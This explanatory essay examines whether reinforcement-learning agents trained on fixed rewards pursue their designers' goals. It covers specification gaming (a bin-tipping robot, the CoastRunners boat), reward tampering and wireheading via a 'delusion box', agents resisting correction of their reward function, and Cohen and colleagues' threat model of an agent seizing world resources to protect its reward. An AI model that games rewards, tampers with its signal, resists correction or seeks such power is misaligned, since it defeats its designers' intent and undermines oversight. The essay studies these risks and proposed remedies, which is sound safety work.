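# Can an agent trained on a fixed reward be trusted to pursue what its makers intended?

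## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour. Designers choose a rule that assigns a number, called the reward, to what the system does, and a training algorithm adjusts the system over many attempts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use the method for game-playing programs, robots and language models. They usually care about something other than the reward itself, such as a clean floor or an honest answer, and use the reward because an algorithm can work with a number.

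Some AI safety researchers have long argued that an agent trained on a fixed reward can't be trusted to pursue what its makers intended once it is too complex to interpret. They argue that training can ensure at most a high score, and that a score that captures a good goal may be too hard to write. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) credits Daniel Dewey with the first formal treatment of the problem, in 2011, which concerned an idealised agent that maximises reward by definition. Today's systems differ from that agent in ways that matter to the argument.

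### A cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problems it describes with a fictional office-cleaning robot. A simplified version of that example has all the parts needed for the argument.

Time is divided into steps, and at each step the world is in some *state*, which includes where the robot, the dirt and the furniture are. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward one square, vacuuming the square it is on, or tipping over a wastepaper bin. It chooses actions using its *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the robot has observed. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to what the robot does or brings about. *Demanding and Designing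 Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes it as a piece of software that runs at the end of every time step and delivers a single number. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the total reward over an episode is the *return*.

Suppose the designers give the robot a reward of 1 for each mess it vacuums up, and an episode lasts five steps. One mess lies two squares away, and a full bin stands beside the robot. If the robot drives to the mess, vacuums it up and then waits, its rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and its return is 1. If it instead alternates between tipping paper out of the bin and vacuuming it up, its rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and its return is 2. That episode ends with two messes on the floor, one more than at the start.

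Most algorithms count later rewards for less, which is called discounting. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from step $t$ onward is

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the episode of honest cleaning is worth 0.81 and the episode of bin-tipping about 1.63.

### How training changes the policy

The aim of training is a policy with a high expected return. The simplest algorithm of the family that later sections rely on is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992; *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the result behind it as the foundation of almost all policy-optimisation methods. After an episode of $T$ steps the algorithm changes the weights, written $\theta$, as follows:

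$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action the robot took in state $s_t$. The gradient, the term with the $\nabla$, is the direction to move the weights to make this action more likely next time. The return $G_t$ sets how far to move, and the learning rate $\alpha$ scales every move. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the update makes behaviour more likely if it led to a positive return and less likely if it led to a negative one.

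Suppose a single weight $\theta$ controls the robot's first choice. The robot tips the bin with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise drives towards the mess. At $\theta = 0$ the two are equally likely, and the gradient is $+0.5$ for tipping and $-0.5$ for driving. With one episode of each kind and a learning rate of 1, the tipping episode adds about 0.81 to the weight and the driving episode subtracts about 0.41. The weight ends near 0.41, which raises the probability of tipping from 50 to 60 per cent. Both episodes earned some reward, so each pushed the weight towards the action taken, but the push towards tipping was twice as large. On average, further rounds keep raising the probability of tipping.

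The *intended goal*, meaning what the designers want done, appears nowhere in this calculation. It can affect the weights only through the return, so the update omits anything the reward function omits. Reward does not appear inside the policy either. The policy maps observations to action probabilities, and the return changes the weights from outside, after the episode ends. The formula is compatible with a robot that tips bins from something like habit, with no representation of a score anywhere in its network, and also with one that predicts the score and acts on the prediction.

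The procedure is also noisy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average but can vary widely from batch to batch, because similar starting points may lead to very different returns. The update credits an action with all the discounted reward that came after it, including reward the action did nothing to cause. If the robot happens to beep just before it vacuums up a mess, that episode makes beeping more likely. Such accidents average out over many episodes, but a coincidence that holds throughout training does not, and the algorithm cannot distinguish it from an actual cause of reward.

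### Why nobody can look up the goal

In a conventional program for a cleaning robot, an engineer could find the lines that define "clean" and change them. A trained network has no such lines, only weights set by the training update. Holtman gives the example of a system that has learned that the floor is made of wood. That knowledge is spread across what Holtman calls "a massive set of opaque numbers", and in 2021 he regarded software that could reliably edit it as an open research problem. When people call a network opaque, they mean that its designers didn't write its goal and can't read it off the weights.

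In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) concluded that nobody can formally verify that neural networks will reliably behave as intended, because the networks are effectively black boxes. Four years earlier, Leike and colleagues were more hopeful, pointing to early successes in interpreting networks and to formal checks on networks with over a million weights, though a large language model has many thousands of times as many weights.

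The robot may also have no goal at all, rather than a hidden one. Ngo and colleagues say a policy has an internally represented goal only if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They leave open how far existing policies do this when they consist of a single network with no separate planning component.

### The premises

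With these pieces in place the argument can be set out in five steps. The third and the fifth are conclusions.

1. Designers cannot install the intended goal directly in a trained network.
2. Training selects among policies by reward alone.
3. So high reward is the most that designers can be assured of.
4. A reward function that captures a good goal is very hard to specify.
5. So designers cannot trust the agent with the intended goal.

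Much of the argument depends on the meaning of "assured". In the strict sense, it means there is a proof that the agent will pursue the intended goal, including in situations that nobody has tried. A record of good behaviour in tests, however long, is not such a proof. Leike and colleagues accept either as a possible "safety certificate" for a trained agent, but add that a formal proof is only as useful as its specification is accurate. A guarantee is therefore hard to get, because it requires both a network whose behaviour can be proved and a precise statement of what the designers want. Leike and colleagues also think that complete trust is impossible and unnecessary, and that it is enough to be confident that new systems are better aligned than current ones. Someone who agrees with them can accept steps 1 to 4 and still dispute step 5, by arguing that people trust many things without proof.

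The claim that training selects by reward alone accurately describes the update but overstates reward's influence on the outcome. Many different policies may earn the same high return in training. Which one emerges also depends on the network's design, its initial weights and the situations it encountered. A language model, for example, has usually learned from a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins. These other influences don't guarantee that the agent will pursue what its designers intended.

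Step 3 is also too strong if it is read as a promise that the agent will earn high reward. Leike and colleagues list several ways an agent can fail to do so, including when rewards come too rarely or the agent explores too little. And an agent that gets high reward is not necessarily pursuing it, because the update selects for the result rather than the motive.

Researchers can argue that a good reward function is hard to write without claiming that it is impossible. Leike and colleagues give a short proof that one exists. They consider the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as its user intends, and reward the agent if and only if its history is in that set. If the set is not empty, any policy that maximises this reward behaves as intended. The proof is sound but has little practical use, because anyone who could write down the set would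 already have solved the problem. Amodei and colleagues similarly argue that, for a robot that sees only part of the office, a reward function equivalent to the true objective always exists but is often prohibitively hard to use.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to write a correct reward function. Holtman complains that researchers like to observe that fallible humans will never write a fully correct one, but seldom go on to write one that is as correct as humanly possible. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from neglect. *Reward Function Design*, an online guide for researchers, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that rewards can produce agents that are not ruthless, but leaves open which reward functions, "if any", would do so in a machine. In practice, designers settle for a *proxy reward*, a reward function that stands in for a goal they cannot score directly.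 For example, a reward for each mess vacuumed is a proxy for a clean office.

### Two links, four outcomes

The argument joins two claims, one about whether the reward function rewards what the designers want and the other about whether the trained agent pursues what the reward function rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the established names for the two problems, outer alignment for getting the training process right and inner alignment for getting the learned model right, and analyzes only outer alignment. Either claim can fail without the other, so there are four possible cases for the cleaning robot.

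| | The agent pursues the reward | The agent pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward matches the intended goal** | The designers pay for floors that stay clean. The robot keeps floors clean, in the training offices and in new ones. | The designers pay for floors that stay clean, but in every training office the dirt lay beside desks. In a new office the robot patrols the desks and ignores the dirt in the corridor. |
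| **The reward does not match the intended goal** | The designers pay per mess vacuumed. The robot tips over bins and vacuums up the paper. | The designers pay per mess vacuumed, but the training offices had no bins. The robot learned to keep floors clean, and goes on doing so with a full bin in reach. |

The robot that patrols the desks is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Better reward design would not have prevented this, because the reward was already correct.

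The robot that leaves the bin alone is a difficult case for the argument. Its reward was flawed, but training failed to make it pursue that reward, and it behaved as its designers wanted. The designers had no guarantee of this, and training in different offices might have produced a robot that tips the bin over. Still, the case shows that a flawed reward function does not by itself determine how an agent behaves. To conclude that an agent will do the wrong thing because its reward is wrong, one has to assume that training made it pursue that reward.

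### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

The phrase "pursues the reward" is ambiguous. A robot rewarded for clean floors might pursue clean floors, or it might pursue the reward signal. If it can reach the machinery that produces the signal, it could get the reward without cleaning. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which encourages the task, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. They point out that the reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer, and that a capable enough agent could alter it.

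The bin-tipping robot is engaged in *specification gaming*, which means getting a high score through an unintended solution. The reward program works as written and counts real messes that the robot has vacuumed up, but the designers chose the wrong thing to count. If the robot instead connects to the office network and edits the program to return the maximum score at every step, it is engaged in *reward tampering*, which means getting a high score by changing the reward signal or the mechanism that produces it. The edit would defeat even a perfect reward function.

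Leike and colleagues recommend a more accurate reward to prevent gaming, and stronger protection for the software, hardware and human feedback behind the reward to prevent tampering. The two behaviours may also suggest different things about the agent. A robot can stumble into tipping bins by trial and error, and the update will then reinforce the habit. It could learn to edit the program in the same way, if the program were easy to reach during training. But if it had never touched the program in training and went looking for it afterwards, that would be much better evidence of *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions according to what the agent believes its *grader* rewards, whatever its makers or users want. The grader is the program, person or *reward model* that assigns the score. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to predict what people would approve.

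Papers use these terms differently. *Reward hacking* commonly covers both gaming and tampering, though Ngo and colleagues apply it to the exploitation of a badly specified reward. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) classes tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming, whereas Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering to exclude ordinary gaming. Some cases are borderline under any definition. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no messes and it covers its own camera, it corrupts the reward program's input without changing the program itself. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering with the input to the reward function, but acknowledge that it is also a form of gaming.

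## AIXI, an agent that maximises reward by definition

Mathematicians have proved that, for small problems, training on reward eventually produces a policy that collects as much reward as possible. No such proof covers a large neural network acting in the real world. Much of the early theory about the dangers of reward instead concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward by definition.

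### Where the proofs hold

The *value* of a state is the discounted return that the best policy would collect from there. If a programmer already knows the rules of the environment, an algorithm by the name of value iteration can compute these values. It starts with 0 for every state and then sweeps through the states again and again, applying

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

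where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Each state's new value is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

The cleaning robot from earlier is beside a bin that never runs out of paper, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Vacuuming up paper from the floor gives a reward of 1. When the floor is clear, tipping the bin gives a reward of 0 but puts paper on the floor. The first sweep gives the papered floor a value of 1 and the clear floor 0. The second raises the clear floor to 0.9, and the third raises the papered floor to 1.81. The values settle at about 5.26 for the papered floor and 4.74 for the clear floor. Every sweep shrinks the largest remaining error to at most 0.9 of its size, so the values converge from any starting point. A robot that always picks the best action according to the converged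 values is optimal.

Q-learning reaches the same result without knowing the rules. It keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for each pair of a state and an action, and adjusts the entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The bracket measures how far the old entry was from what the robot has just experienced. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values. Their proof needs a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. The robot must also keep trying every action in every state indefinitely.

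Large networks in the real world violate most of these conditions. A network has no separate entry for each state, so an update made in one situation alters its output in others, and in some simple cases Q-learning with shared weights never converges. No robot visits every possible state of an office even once, and it can't repeat a damaging action, such as driving down the stairs, an unlimited number of times. It also sees only part of the office, whereas using the table requires knowing exactly which state it is in.

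Even where the proofs apply, a flawed reward can still lead to behaviour the makers didn't intend. The bin-tipping policy above is optimal under the given reward. If the table included an action that edits the reward program, and the robot tried it often enough, Q-learning would converge on using it.

### The definition of AIXI

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI as a model of an ideally intelligent agent. It interacts with its environment in a loop, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out: the agent sends an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* begins with the easier case in which the agent knows the true probabilities of everything the environment might send. The agent then only has to choose the actions with the highest expected total reward. AIXI extends this to an agent that doesn't know what environment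 it is in. At step $k$, with $m$ as the last step it cares about, it takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-|q|}$$

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the agent's entire environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that can run any such program. The last sum includes only the programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in the history under consideration. AIXI favours simple explanations by giving each program a weight of $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much.

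The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step $m$. The alternating sums and maxima to their left represent planning. The sums average over what the environment might send back, using the weights, and the maxima encode the assumption that the agent will choose the best action at each later step, given what it has seen by then. The $\arg\max$ at the front selects the current action with the highest score.

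Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, and only one step remains. In the first program, 10 bits long, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In the second, 12 bits long, the rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 0.8 and goes left.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) credits Hutter with proving that AIXI is optimal, meaning that it maximises expected future value, and that no computer could run it. AIXI's definition requires weighing every possible program, including those that never finish.

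The square bracket is the important part of the formula for the argument about trained agents. AIXI ranks its actions by the reward it predicts, whereas reward acts on a REINFORCE policy only from outside. AIXI therefore pursues reward by definition, which is a large part of why Alex Turner considers it a poor model of trained networks. The bracket contains the numbers that reach the agent's input, not the state of the office floor.

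### Dewey's case against reinforcement learners

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since people want other things, highly intelligent agents of this type would often act against human goals. Designers can get useful work from such an agent by arranging its surroundings so that useful work is the only way to get reward, but on Dewey's account the agent serves human goals only while the arrangement forces it to. A more intelligent agent can find more ways around the arrangement, which makes it harder to use.

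*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the same point with chess. A reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing is enough to make a moderately intelligent agent try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that it could modify its sensors to report the maximum reward whatever happened on the board.

Before Dewey, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued, as LessWrong notes, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Dewey's remedy was a "value learner", an agent that tries to learn its utility function. He shows that a reward-maximising agent has a motive to control its reward, but not how capable it must be before that motive affects what it does. A fixed reward may work indefinitely for a chess program that can only move pieces.

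### The delusion box

Also in 2011, Ring and Orseau made the motive precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They split the world into an inner environment and a *delusion box*, a device that all the agent's observations must pass through. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to output anything, including the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

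The agent isn't certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Hibbard states the two bounds that matter. Using the box is worth at least $p$, because it pays 1 if it exists, and the bound counts nothing if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $pr + (1-p)$, which is $r$ if the box exists and a perfect 1 if it doesn't. The agent must therefore prefer the box once

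$$p > pr + (1 - p)$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(2 - r) > 1$, or

$$p > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ the threshold is two thirds. At $p = 0.7$, for instance, the expected reward is at least 0.7 from the box and at most 0.65 from honest work. Raising the reward for honest work raises the threshold, to about 0.91 at $r = 0.9$, but only a perfect reward for honest work would keep the agent away from the box permanently. The bounds also favour honest work, since they assume that it earns the maximum reward whenever there is no box. An agent that expected 0.5 from honest work in either case would switch once $p$ passed one half.

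Hibbard points out that exploration can bring $p$ as close to 1 as one likes. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident as their argument requires. This assumption is reasonable for an ideal learner with unlimited time, but a real agent may never discover its box. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can.

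Researchers call this behaviour *wireheading*, an extreme form of reward tampering named after an experiment in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. Ring and Orseau found that some agents with aims other than maximising reward do it too. An agent that has to reach a goal will use the box if the goal is defined purely by what it observes, because it can show itself the right observations sooner than it could get them from the world outside. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Of the four agents they studied, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because faked observations contain nothing new about the world outside.

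Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that a wireheading agent would be as harmless as someone in a stupor. The reward maximiser only needs to overwrite the reward, so it can keep receiving accurate information about everything else. They then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the code can only stay as it is or turn into that of a "simpleton" that never earns any reward, the best policy for collecting reward is also the best policy for survival. They expect the result to hold more widely, but their argument covers only that case.

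AIXI can't reason about its survival in this way, because its equation places the agent outside the environment. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that a reward maximiser may never become superintelligent, because an agent that doesn't model itself can't protect or improve its own hardware. This objection applies to AIXI as defined, but it has less force against a practical system whose world model includes the computer it runs on.

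### When the agent has to infer what reward means

AIXI pursues the reward signal because Hutter's equation defines it as an agent that maximises that signal. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that instead has to learn its goal from what it observes, and conclude that it would come to behave in much the same way. Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as reward.

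Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The "distal" one is that reward equals the number on the box, and the "proximal" one is that it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. It receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis, the one its designers had in mind. No experiment could refute the proximal hypothesis in favour of the distal one, because all the evidence arrives through the camera.

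The full argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen explained most of them, and where they might fail, in a podcast interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.** Cohen thinks that difficult and valuable work requires this, because the agent has to find out as it goes along what earns reward. He grants that a policy for a narrow task may do without it. Critics dispute this assumption more for what it implies about motives than for what it implies about ability, since an agent could understand perfectly well where its reward comes from and still be pursuing something else. Cohen's answer is that an agent that deliberately seeks reward for some further reason will act in the same way.

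2. **The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.** Cohen has himself designed an agent that violates this assumption, so it is not inevitable. He expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it unless somebody makes a special effort.

3. **The agent has no strong initial bias towards the distal hypothesis.** This depends on the task. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it that scores chess games, so the program would never bother to test the second idea. An agent that must understand cameras and computers anyway can represent the proximal hypothesis at little extra cost.

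4. **Testing the two hypotheses is cheap.** An agent with many possible actions can probably find an inexpensive experiment. One that can only move chess pieces may not be able to find any.

5. **Enough power to secure the reward is attainable.** In Cohen's account, the best way to maximise the number the camera sees is to take over the world and devote all available resources to protecting that number. Cutting the risk of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million would be worth almost any amount of energy, because nothing in the goal counts energy as a cost.

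6. **A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that power.** The paper's authors add this in an article for The Decoder, where they conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the contest as one over resources such as energy, which would leave people with none for growing food.

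The first four assumptions imply that the agent will interfere with its reward, and the last two imply that this interference will be catastrophic. One can accept the first conclusion without the second. For example, an agent on an isolated computer might tamper with a test but have no means of doing anything more.

The assumption about initial bias looks like the most promising one for designers to try to make false. An interviewer suggested teaching the agent during training that pieces of paper don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal to mark a false reward, such as a button, and the proximal hypothesis would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". He thought that repeating this might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent ever to consider, and wanted people to investigate, but nobody can be sure in advance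 how complicated it would need to be.

The other interviewer asked why such an agent wouldn't just edit its own memory, which seems much easier than conquering the world. Cohen answered that an agent that did only this would expect people to shut it down the next day. This answer applies to an agent that cares about reward in the distant future, but a *myopic* agent, which maximises only the next reward, has no such reason to prevent a shutdown. Cohen and colleagues discuss five possible solutions, though they have concerns about all of them: myopia, imitating people, aversion to risk, inferring goals from human behaviour, and choosing at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best.

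### Three repairs and what they leave unsolved

Wireheading pays because the agent ranks its plans by the signal it expects to receive. Three proposals change what it ranks them by.

Hibbard proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he uses this belief to judge whether they are happy. A film of happy dogs would change what he saw without changing how he thought his dogs were. Similarly, a cleaning robot that knew it had programmed its camera to show a clean floor would still model the floor as dirty, so it would gain no utility from the trick.

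The utility function now has to refer to things in a model that doesn't exist when the designers write the function. They can supply a model of chess in advance, but the agent has to learn its model of the physical world. Hibbard proposes giving the agent descriptions, images and other specifications to match to structures in the learned model, and he accepts that the matching may fail. He uses examples to show that such agents avoid delusion, but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* he also concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad one would have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and Hutter are more doubtful, because writing a utility function over the model's contents may be very hard if the model is an opaque neural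 network.

*Embedded Agency* gives a more favourable account of a related design by Dewey, in which the agent evaluates possible futures with its own utility function instead of predicting what a reward channel will deliver. It says that attempts to stop a reward maximiser from wireheading tend to fail one after another, whereas this change makes the problem vanish. The claim that the problem vanishes is too strong unless the utility function concerns the world itself, because Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has its own utility function and still uses the delusion box. *Embedded Agency* also notes that, even with this design, an agent that learns its values from people may find it easier to alter those people, for instance by giving them a drug, than to give them what they originally wanted.

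Everitt and Hutter try to keep the convenience of reward while removing the motive to fake it. In their *value reinforcement learning*, a reward is evidence about an unknown true utility function. The agent makes two predictions for any state it might bring about. One, written $B(r \mid s)$, is the probability that it will observe reward $r$ there. The other, $C(r \mid s)$, is the probability that the true utility of the state is $r$, given what it currently believes about utility. They allow the agent only those actions for which

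$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state that might follow.

Consider a chess agent that has no idea yet which positions are wins, with possible rewards of −1, 0 and 1. It gives each reward a probability of one third of being a position's true utility. If it rigs its sensor to report 1, it can predict an observed reward of 1 with certainty. The two predictions disagree, so the rule forbids the action, and the designers never had to list sensor-rigging as an offence. Everitt and Hutter prove that for the permitted actions the observed reward drops out of the agent's calculation, leaving only the expected utility of the state:

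$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The rule does all the work. Without it, they show, their agent values actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

The proof depends on the two predictions agreeing whenever there has been no tampering. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify the initial beliefs about utility, $C(u)$, so that the predictions reliably agree. If they disagree without tampering, the rule will forbid actions that involve no tampering. The main analysis also covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, rather than a robot that learns over years.

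Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call the third repair current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent predicts what each plan would bring about and scores the result with its current reward function, even if the plan would replace that function along the way. Suppose the cleaning robot can either spend five steps vacuuming up one mess or rewrite its reward program to give a reward of 1 per step. The second plan would score up to 5 under the rewritten program, but the robot uses the current program, which scores it 0 because nothing gets vacuumed up. The robot therefore chooses to vacuum up the mess.

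This design removes the motive to edit the reward program, but not the motive to feed it false inputs. The robot that covers its camera would still do so, since the current program would score the blank image highly. The design may also make errors harder to correct. If the robot takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent an engineer's correction, because the change would lead to a worse score by its current function. Everitt and his co-authors' longer 2019 paper on reward tampering addresses this by having the agent plan as though its current function would stay in force. It treats tampering with the inputs as a separate problem that needs its own solution.

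All three repairs assume that designers can build an agent with a world model and a planner, and can choose what the planner evaluates. Designers who train a single network with REINFORCE can't make that choice. The repairs also address only tampering. A robot will keep tipping over the bin if its utility function, prior beliefs or current reward function still counts messes vacuumed.

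## The boat-racing agent and rewards written by hand

An agent can go wrong without tampering with anything if its designers reward the wrong thing. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported the best-known example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced.

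The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

This was specification gaming rather than tampering, because the agent never interfered with the score counter. Like the bin-tipping robot, it may have been acting from habit rather than pursuing points.

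DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a failure of *reward shaping*, in which designers add payments along the way to make a task easier to learn. These payments can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". To meet that condition, designers assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and pay the agent for the change when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

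$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the reward for each move is the change in a score assigned to the boat's position, then without discounting, a boat that circles back to its starting point receives a total reward of zero. In CoastRunners, the targets gave the boat more reward each time it circled.

Even a small reward for an intermediate step can have this effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward $M$ for reaching the final goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A flawed reward function also gives the agent $M/20$ for every step it spends at a useful halfway point. If $M$ is 100 and the delay is 1,000 steps, pursuing the final goal earns about 0.1 per step, whereas waiting at the halfway point earns 5. An agent that maximises its average reward will wait there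 forever.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to find how general the problem is. They compare a proxy with a "true" reward function, which captures exactly what the designers want. With $J_1$ for a policy's expected return under the proxy and $J_2$ for its expected return under the true reward, the pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

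$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The definition doesn't require training to ever make this switch. Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict test because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through.

Their example is a robot that cleans a three-room house, but two rooms are enough to show the idea. Suppose a clean kitchen is worth 3 to the owner and a clean bedroom is worth 1. The designers consider two proxies, one that gives a reward of 1 for each clean room and one that rewards only a clean bedroom.

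| The robot cleans | True return | Proxy: 1 per room | Proxy: bedroom only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bedroom | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The kitchen | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both rooms | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The bedroom-only proxy is hackable. A robot that switches from the kitchen to the bedroom raises its proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 3 to 1. The per-room proxy is unhackable on these four policies. It treats the two rooms as equal when they aren't, but it never ranks two policies in the wrong order. A proxy that rewarded only the kitchen would also be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues say that, in general, designers can leave out details as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any one of those they include.

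The per-room proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen with probability 0.6 and never cleans the bedroom. Its true return is 1.8 and its proxy return is 0.6. If it switches to always cleaning the bedroom and never the kitchen, its proxy return rises to 1 while its true return falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment with a finite number of states and actions. They consider the set of all stationary policies, which assign fixed action probabilities to each state. If two reward functions are unhackable on that set, then at least one of them gives every policy the same return, or both rank all policies identically. An unhackable proxy therefore cannot be useful if it simplifies the true reward by ignoring some distinctions between policies.

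The two-room house shows why. Let $k$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the robot cleans the kitchen and the bedroom. The true return is $3k + b$ and the proxy return is $k + b$. On a graph of $k$ against $b$, policies with equal true return lie on a straight line, and so do policies with equal proxy return. If the two sets of lines have different slopes, moving in some direction on the graph increases the proxy return and decreases the true return. In larger environments, the return is still a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights.

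The theorem rules out nearly perfect proxies as well as terrible ones. Suppose the designers set the reward at 3 for cleaning the kitchen and 1.01 for cleaning the bedroom. If the robot becomes 10 percentage points more likely to clean the bedroom and 3.35 points less likely to clean the kitchen, the proxy return rises by 0.0005 and the true return falls by 0.0005. The proxy is therefore hackable, although no owner would notice the loss.

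### Limiting the set of policies

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if one considers only policies whose proxy return is close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Ignoring the bad policies that training is supposed to eliminate therefore doesn't avoid the problem. In the two-room house, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 88 per cent of the time has a proxy return of 1.88 and a true return of 3.88. One that always cleans the bedroom and cleans the kitchen 90 per cent of the time has a higher proxy return, 1.90, but a lower true return, 3.70. Both proxy returns are close to the maximum of 2.

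For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues find that any true reward has a proxy that is unhackable on the list without simply reproducing the true ranking. The per-room proxy on the four policies in the table is an example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) don't all lie on a single line. The proof starts from the true reward, so it is of little use to designers who can't write that reward down.

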